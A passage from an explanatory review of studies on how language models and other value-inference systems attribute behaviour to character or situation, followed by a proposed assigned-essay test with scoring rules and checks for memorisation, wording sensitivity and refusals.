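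Tests that change only the name in a story have a benchmark of sorts, because an observer with no beliefs about the groups should explain both versions in the same way. The models explained them differently, and Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure. Their detailed results are more mixed. Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more personal explanations than men from the same groups, while White and Black men both received mainly external ones. Models often attributed the failures of Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people to personal causes. With so many groups, settings and models, some differences would pass a 95% significance test by chance, and with only five male and five female names per group, a few unusual names could affect the results.

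Adding a second person to the story also changed the models' explanations. When two people both succeeded, Aya and Llama gave more personal explanations than for one person alone, but Qwen gave more external ones. When both failed, all three models shifted towards personal causes. This is roughly the opposite of what the extra information warrants. If two people fail the same exam, the exam is more likely to have been hard, so an observer who starts out unsure should give difficulty more weight than after a single failure. How much more depends on what the observer already believed about the exam, but the direction of the shift is fairly clear.

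### Hints the model writes for itself

*Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit, 2026) tested three small open models on classifying tweets sent during disasters. One tweet, posted during a California wildfire, gave a link for anyone with horses that needed shelter. Llama 3 reasoned step by step and concluded that the writer was asking for help. When the prompt also included a sentence about the writer's goal, the model correctly concluded that the writer was offering help.

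The models wrote these hints themselves. Before judging whether a writer was seeking or offering help, a model described the writer's goal. Before judging a tweet's theme, such as volunteering or damaged infrastructure, it summarised the tweet. Salemi and colleagues regard this summary as knowledge of the situation. They scored the results with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and gives every category equal weight. The goal hint raised Llama 3's score on two sets of English wildfire tweets, from 80.8 to 88.7 and from 82.5 to 86.2. The summary hint raised its theme scores on the same sets from 74.0 to 79.3 and from 79.4 to 83.2. For tweets in other languages, the hints gave the best result in 8 of 12 comparisons.

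The model wrote the hint from the same tweet, so it gained no new facts. It had failed to use something it could already work out, much like the observers who predicted better after recalling the length of a menu. This doesn't establish that the original failure was an attribution bias, because a summary might help a model classify any text, whatever mistake it had been making. The word "need" may simply have misled Llama 3 about the horses.

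Salemi and colleagues also asked each model 200 times which kind of cause matters more for detecting a writer's intent. By the researchers' standard, all three models underrated personal causes, which is the reverse of the usual human error. But the question was about a classification task in general, and a model can answer it poorly and still judge individual people well. The tweets have labels from human annotators, which makes them a more reliable benchmark than most in this area. However, the labels record what annotators thought each tweet was for, and nobody asked the people who wrote them.

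### A whistleblower's motives

Models can agree with people about whether someone is good but disagree about why she acted. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story in which Dr Schmitt bills a health insurer for treatment that patients never received. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either stays silent or informs the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In an earlier study, two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated Dr Bauer's character and motives from 1 to 6. Wu and Dreher gave the same questions to five models and collected 200 answers for each ending and each group. They told the models to answer as a German of a given age and gender.

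The models ranked Dr Bauer's character across the four endings much as people did. For the smaller group, each model's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95. But a correlation over only four averages can be high even when a model barely distinguishes two of the endings. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.92 but gave his character almost the same rating for staying silent (4.09) as for going to the newspaper (4.08).

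The motives differed more. The table shows how the average ratings changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent, using the version of the story given to the smaller group:

| Rating | Change among people | Range of changes across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
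| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought that a whistleblower acted from duty and perhaps some ill will towards the colleague. They rated the desire to help no higher in the whistleblower than in someone who kept quiet, whereas every model rated it higher in the whistleblower. No model's hostility rating rose as much as people's did. Averaged over all the endings, the models rated the desire to help 1.13 points higher than people did and the sense of duty 0.70 higher. They rated hostility 1.07 points lower and self-interest 0.91 lower.

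Among people, each extra point of hostility went with a rating of Dr Bauer's character about 0.13 to 0.15 of a point lower, after allowing for the other motives. This link was also significantly weaker in four of the five models. Part of the difference may come from how the models used the scale. Between 45% and 71% of their answers gave the maximum rating to all three questions about duty, and ratings that hardly vary can't be strongly related to anything. Wu and Dreher caution that the study uses a single story and doesn't explain the difference. Training text, later training and how the models interpreted the prompt could all have contributed.

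### Whether people assume the worst

The whistleblower study compares the models' judgments only with people's. Dr Bauer is fictional and has no true motive to check them against, so the models' judgments may be too kind, or people's may be too suspicious.

*The Worst-Motive Fallacy* offers some support for the second possibility. In one of its stories, a politician plans to hire an engineer both because he needs work and because she wants him to send her opponent's supporters misleading messages about the date of the vote. He refuses to send them. She can still give him ordinary work, or she can hire a hacker who will mislead the voters. Participants predicted her choice, rated how good or bad each motive was, and said what they would do in her place. Across four such stories, the 323 participants tended to expect the character to pursue whichever motive they considered worse. They also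 expected characters to act on the more extreme motive, but the first result held after the researchers controlled for extremity.

A preregistered replication with 967 people used the four original stories and eight new ones. It reproduced the effect in the original stories but found no overall tendency to expect the worse motive to win. In the new stories, the good motives were more extreme than the bad ones (7.38 against 5.63 points from neutral), which could have cancelled the effect, but the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the data. They also excluded 41% of the responses, mostly because people failed attention checks or took the test more than once.

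A second finding, that participants expected the characters to act worse than they said they would themselves, did hold across all twelve stories. This would be an error on average if the characters were ordinary people and the participants described themselves honestly. Both conditions are doubtful. People tend to flatter themselves in surveys, and one of the characters is already planning to rob a pensioner, so expecting him to act badly is hardly an error.

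Some evidence suggests that people are too suspicious, but it doesn't settle whether people or the models were closer to the truth about Dr Bauer. The difference between them does suggest that models don't simply copy the human habit. If the models had absorbed it from people's writing and nothing had changed it since, we would expect them to have suspected the whistleblower about as much as people did. A developer who used these models in place of human raters would get the ranking of Dr Bauer's actions roughly right but the reasons for it wrong.

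### Blame for people under orders

The newest test comes closer to the Castro experiment because some of its characters act under orders. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes an artillery exercise in which a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to hit. The platoon leader and the soldier who fires both know that workers are cleaning one of them, but the general doesn't. The platoon leader orders a strike on that building, and the workers are injured. Models rated each person's responsibility and blame as "high", "medium", "low" or "no". Other questions came from real disputes posted on Reddit.

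The models were scored against the judgments of two psychology experts who worked independently. The experts agreed on 86.8% of the questions, and Yu and colleagues kept only those 7,639. Of the 32 models, Grok-4.3 did best, matching the experts 58% of the time. Larger open models generally agreed with the experts more than smaller ones did. The experts' agreement makes the labels reliable, but both experts could still be wrong in the same way, for example by giving too little weight to the orders a person was following. The overall score also doesn't show whether a model is too hard or too easy on people who were following orders.

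Yu and colleagues then searched the internal activity of five small models for information about coercion. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from this activity whether the person in the story had acted freely. The probes mostly did better than chance, by amounts that varied between models. They also altered the activity in the direction that a probe associated with acting freely, and checked whether the model assigned more responsibility or blame. In all five models, changes at some intermediate stage of processing had this effect more reliably than random changes of the same size. Information about whether the person had acted deliberately, and whether he had a duty to prevent the harm, had more consistent effects. These models therefore represent something about coercion and can use it. But they may still make too little allowance for it, just as Gilbert's distracted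 listeners remembered the speaker's instructions and made too little allowance for them.

The assigned-essay experiment would address that question directly. Malberg and colleagues mention it as an established method but use the actor-observer comparison instead. A search of preprints found no study in which a language model reads an essay written under instruction and judges what the writer believes, though one may have appeared elsewhere. Questions about blame are a poor substitute. A student told to defend Castro deserves little blame for the essay whether or not he agrees with it, so a model could excuse him and still be wrong about his opinion.

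## How to design a test for a value-inference system

The assigned-essay experiment is a good basis for a better test because it varies the chooser's action and her situation separately. Using it on a language model would also require a benchmark for each essay. Comparing the model's conclusions with the benchmark would reveal an error, and changing the strength of the instruction would show whether the conclusions change with it. The same procedure works for IRL algorithms and preference models, and for other errors. Researchers have carried out each of these steps, but mostly in separate studies, so the combined procedure is a proposal.

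### Six cases

An essay test needs two actions, supporting a policy and opposing it. It also needs three situations, in which the author chooses a side, is told to support the policy, or is told to oppose it. The essays should stay the same across situations, because people may write weaker essays when told which side to take, and the test should measure only the system's response to the instruction.

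Experimenters usually leave out authors who defy the instruction, but these cases matter. Suppose that attitudes follow the museum visitors' bell curve and that the instruction has a strength of 3 in either direction. The log-odds formula then gives these estimates for the author of a supporting essay:

| Situation | Correct estimate of the author's attitude |
|---|---|
| Told to support the policy | 0.06 |
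| Free to choose | 0.41 |
| Told to oppose the policy | 0.86 |

The estimates for an opposing essay are the same numbers with minus signs. A system that becomes more cautious whenever a prompt mentions an instruction could get the first case right but would get the third badly wrong.

Each type of system needs its own version of the test:

| System | What varies | What the experimenter measures |
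|---|---|---|
| IRL algorithm | Whether visitors donate, and whether a guide is watching | Estimated generosity |
| Preference model | Which answer annotators prefer, and whether a guideline tells them to mark one down | Difference between the answers' scores |
| Language model | Which side an essay takes, and whether someone assigned it | Rating of the author's opinion |

Suppose simulated annotators value medical advice at 1 unit, and a guideline against it pushes their choices 3 units the other way. They will choose an answer with advice over one without it only 12% of the time. An ordinary preference model will score the answer with advice 2 units lower, although the annotators like it 1 unit more.

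The situation in a test must not change what the action appears to be. Walker and colleagues discuss a 1976 experiment in which observers judged a woman to be a more anxious person if they thought she was talking about sex than if they thought she was talking about politics. Observers who allowed for the embarrassing topic should have judged her less anxious. But the topic may also have made ambiguous fidgeting look like anxiety, which would have given them stronger evidence of anxiety to begin with. A test can avoid this problem by using a clearly argued essay as the action, because the essay's position is clear whatever the writer's situation.

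### Scoring the discount

The size of the discount can be calculated from the gap between the system's estimates for supporting and opposing essays:

discount = 1 − (gap when the side was assigned) / (gap when the author chose)

With the values above, the correct gap is 0.83 for freely chosen essays and 0.13 for assigned ones, so an unbiased observer discounts by about 84%. A system with gaps of 0.83 and 0.50 discounts by only 40%, less than half as much as it should. The Duke students who read about Castro discounted by 50% on their own scale. Walker and colleagues use the same ratio of gaps to summarise their model's behaviour.

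The score is a ratio, so it lets us compare systems with different scales, but it doesn't show how extreme their estimates are. A system with gaps of 8.3 and 1.3 would get a perfect score, though all its estimates would be ten times too large.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) point out in *HumanStudy-Bench* that correlation has the same weakness. They use Lin's concordance coefficient, which also falls when answers are on the wrong scale. The system with estimates ten times too large would have a correlation of 1 with the correct answers but a concordance of about 0.2. When they had language models play the participants in 12 classic studies, the best set-up reached a concordance of 0.265 with the effects found in people. They calculated that an ideal repetition with real people would reach about 0.93. An experimenter should therefore report the gaps themselves as well as the discount.

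### Simulated choosers

The 84% figure depends on an assumed instruction strength. A real test needs a better source for its benchmark, and the simplest is a simulated chooser whose preferences the experimenter sets.

Gelpí and colleagues have already run a similar test on a language model. They simulated an office worker, Alice, who liked certain foods, including Thai and Indian. In three of four scenes she ate something else because of illness, her location or the limited choice available. When asked directly about her tastes, GPT-4o gave a 62% probability to explanations in which she liked plain or comfort food, and only 5% to the two that named Thai or Indian food. Using Bayes' rule, as in the example of the diner who found the Japanese restaurant closed, raised the 5% to 37%. GPT-4o's direct answer looks like correspondence bias, although the study had only one such character and didn't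 show her making the same choices freely.

Simulated choosers make only the mistakes their designer thought of. For another set of tests, Gelpí and colleagues calculated the benchmark by assuming that diners think any restaurant has a 95% chance of being open, and that they move at random 1% of the time. A system with a more realistic theory of diners could score lower against this benchmark. An IRL algorithm can also do well merely because it uses the same choice formula as the simulation, so an experimenter should simulate several kinds of chooser.

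Language models told what to value are less reliable as choosers, because they may not follow the instruction. In the games that Abels and colleagues used, the average estimate of the weight on money was 0.47 when the intended weight was one third and 0.48 when it was one half. Either the models behaved almost the same under both instructions, or the inference method failed to detect the difference.

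### Real choosers

Hu and colleagues had real people rate how much they liked the side dishes they had picked. This method requires no theory of how people choose, but it assumes that they know their preferences and report them honestly, which is a safer assumption for side dishes than for votes.

Essays add another problem because writing in favour of a policy may change the writer's opinion. An experimenter could avoid this by surveying a class's opinions weeks in advance, then assigning sides at random and recording who defies the instruction. The benchmark would be the average surveyed attitude of the writers in each of the six cases. If students defied the instruction at the same rate as in Sherman's study, one third, about 100 of 300 students with assigned sides would do so. This proposed study would cost more than a simulation, but its benchmark wouldn't depend on a formula.

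### Measured compliance

An easier method is to measure what percentage of people comply with an instruction and put the result into Bayes' rule. Sherman found that about 67% complied, while Morris and Larrick's participants assumed 85%. If opinion is evenly divided and the log-odds formula holds, an observer should discount by about a third at 67% compliance and two thirds at 85%. These figures hardly change if the standard deviation of attitudes rises from 1 to 2.5.

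The compliance rate used in a test can determine whether a system appears to adjust too much or too little. A system that discounts by 40% adjusts slightly too much if 67% of people comply and far too little if 85% do.

The compliance rate on one topic doesn't reliably predict the rate on another, so Sherman's figure for essays about a campus policy may not hold for essays about Castro. The system being tested may also lack the rate, so an experimenter could state it in half of the prompts. If stating the rate corrects the system's inferences, its error came from a wrong estimate of how often people comply with instructions.

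### Stronger and weaker instructions

Testing only one strength of instruction can give a false pass. The table compares the correct gap with those of three faulty systems, all of which leave a gap of about 0.50 under the strongest instruction:

| Strength of instruction | Neutral authors who comply | Correct gap | Same discount for any instruction | Thinks instructions are a third as strong | Makes 47% of the correct adjustment |
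|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

A system that applies the same discount to every instruction looks almost perfect when the instruction has a strength of 1. Its mistake becomes obvious only when the instruction gets stronger and its answers don't change. An experimenter could vary the strength by making an assignment worth a little extra credit in one version and half of the course grade in another, then measure compliance with each.

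The last two columns are so similar that varying the strength of the instructions would hardly separate them. Asking each system how many neutral authors would comply, much as Morris and Larrick asked people, would separate them better. At a strength of 3, a system that underestimates the strength of instructions would answer 73%, while one that estimates it correctly but adjusts too little for it would answer 95%.

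Asking about compliance can also reveal two errors that cancel out. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the classic results would look the same if observers wrongly believed that instructions always work and then failed to use that belief. An observer who makes both errors might happen to discount by the right amount, but his answer about compliance would still show the false belief.

### The mirror test

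A system that discounts by 40% when it should discount by 84% may underrate the influence of situations in particular, or it may allow too little for any known cause. Only the first is a bias towards character. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to reverse the test, as Quattrone did with people, by telling the system the writer's attitude and asking how much pressure the writer was under.

Suppose the possible pressures follow the same bell curve as the attitudes did. By symmetry, the correct gap in estimated pressure is 0.83 if the authors are neutral. It is 0.13 if they already hold the view they express with a strength of 3. The two tests together give different patterns:

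| System | Gap in estimated attitude, instruction known | Gap in estimated pressure, attitude known |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Makes too little allowance for any known cause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Underrates situations | 0.50 | 0.13 or less |

Telling a system in the second row to pay more attention to situations would be the wrong remedy because it could make the system's estimates of pressure worse. This use of the mirror test on a language model is a proposal.

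### Tracing the route

Each of the three routes calls for a different change to the system, followed by a repeat of the test.

If the error came from the labels, retraining on corrected labels should remove it. If careful annotators are too expensive, a program using Bayes' rule could supply the corrected labels. The improvement has to be larger than the differences between training runs. When Itzhak and colleagues finetuned each model three times with different random seeds, bias scores varied slightly more between runs than measures such as factual knowledge did.

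If the error came from the structure, supplying the missing variable should help. For an IRL algorithm, this means adding a term for the guide and recording when she was watching. For a language model, it can mean describing the situation in the prompt, as in the hints Salemi and colleagues tested. If a hint doesn't help, though, the model may have failed to use it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test of four models on 500 everyday choices in which the prompt stated the decisive constraint. The models still chose wrongly between 3.6% and 36.4% of the time.

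An experimenter can test whether a bias comes from pretraining by comparing the base model with the finetuned one, but should also swap finetuning data between models, because the comparison alone can mislead. Itzhak and colleagues did such a swap and traced the overall pattern of biases mainly to the base models. Their before-and-after scores alone would have suggested that finetuning created the biases. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, finetuning changed the score of a model called OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32 and that of another, T5, from −0.03 to 0.50. Base models may answer too erratically for a bias to show until they are finetuned.

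### Famous experiments

The Castro experiment, like the sandwich-board study, is so famous that a language model may have learned its result in training. The model might imitate the Duke students, or it might repeat the textbook view that an assigned essay reveals nothing about its author. The second response would discount the essay by 100%, and an experimenter without a benchmark could mistake that for good judgment.

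Models have memorized a good deal of published psychology. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that 21 models could recall items from well-known questionnaires, score them, and adjust their answers to reach a target score. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a way to check whether a model has memorized a study. The researchers gave a model the study's reference and main claim, but no data, and asked for the effect size. They flagged the study if the answer was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published result.

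Bose tested whether a model was remembering a conformity experiment by replacing the original lines with an invented equivalent, strings of symbols. The prompt named the experiment and described the model as someone who values group harmony. Llama 3.3 70B gave the group's wrong answer 46% of the time with the lines but only 4% of the time with the symbols, so it was probably recalling the original task.

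Recognising an experiment doesn't always make a model answer as people did. When Liu, Shang and colleagues rewrote the materials of two studies, the models' agreement with the human results fell by at most 5.2 percentage points on their measure. In one study, people called a harmful side effect intentional more readily than a helpful one. DeepSeek V3.2 recognised this study every time and gpt-oss-120B only 5% of the time, yet both reproduced the effect almost perfectly. Both models usually recognised the other study, a game about trust, but neither reproduced its results well.

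New material is still worth using because it takes little effort to write. For example, the essays could be about parking rules at an invented university. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) suggests searching the training text of fully open models, or using data published after a model's cutoff date, though outsiders can't verify that date.

### Small changes of wording

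A model's answer can depend on details that shouldn't matter. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) compared the classic trolley problem, about diverting a runaway trolley, with an equivalent version set in the sky. A model called Aya-23 rated the diversion permissible 2.8% of the time in the classic version and 100% of the time in the sky version. An experimenter should therefore write each of the six cases in several ways and include the variation between wordings in the margin of error.

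Models can also miss a small change that matters a great deal. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, altered a word or two in 30 moral scenarios and compared people's ratings with those of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Negative ratings mean that an action is immoral:

| What the person did | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
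| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Closed the elevator before an elderly neighbour could get in | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Closed the elevator before an elderly mosquito could get in | 1.22 | −3.28 |

A model might fail to discount an assigned essay as evidence of the author's views because it overlooked the small edit from "the author chose this side" to "the author was given this side", not because of a belief about character. To check, an experimenter could add a sentence in which the author later either repeats the essay's view to a friend or rejects it. If the model also misses this difference, it probably has a general problem with small edits.

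### Ratings at the end of the scale

Language models often use only part of a rating scale. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of ChatGPT with 940 people who rated 60 situations. ChatGPT's ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly in 52 of the situations. In Wu and Dreher's whistleblower study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of the doctor's sense of duty did not vary for two of the four endings.

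Answers bunched at the ends of a scale distort the measured discount for assigned essays. Suppose a system would rate writers of opposing essays 9 points apart if they chose their side and 5 points apart if they were assigned it, a discount of 44%. A scale from 1 to 7 caps the first gap at 6, so the measured discount falls to 17%. Milder essays would keep answers away from the ends.

### Refusals and repeated answers

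A model may refuse to guess a stranger's political opinions more often in some of the six cases than in others. The remaining answers would then not be comparable, so experimenters should count refusals separately for each case. When Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between two groups in a named experiment, it refused 23.8% of the time, but no more than 2.5% of the time if the prompt gave it a personality. Bose's software first recorded these refusals as unreadable answers because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model used curly ones.

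Repeated answers from one model are so alike that they can also distort a test. In Bose's version of the false consensus test, gpt-oss-120B made a choice and estimated how many other runs of the same model would make the same one. The runs agreed so often that the model's estimates were 3.8 to 18.5 points too low. Bose concludes that the test needs an outside population. The essay test would be better with many topics and authors than with many repeats of the same question.

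### Corrections that go too far

A remedy can replace one error with its opposite. Bose also tested whether gpt-oss-120B, like people, chooses a sure option more often for gains than for losses. When the prompt named the experiment, the model chose the sure option more often for gains, by 62 percentage points. With one added sentence describing the model as sceptical and comfortable with disagreement, it chose the sure option more often for losses, by 32 points. Telling a model to remember the power of situations might similarly push its discount past 84%.

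A correction can also make the gap for assigned essays look right without fixing the fault. Suppose it reduces the faulty system's gap from 0.83 to 0.20 for essays whose authors chose their side, and from 0.50 to 0.12 for assigned essays. The gap for assigned essays is now almost exactly right, but the discount is still 40%, and the system no longer learns much from the essays whose authors chose their side. An experimenter should therefore repeat all six cases and the mirror test after any correction.

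If an author was told to write in support of a policy and the essay is half-hearted, a system can be justified in inferring that the author opposes the policy. A negative estimate therefore doesn't always mean that the system overcorrected for the instruction.
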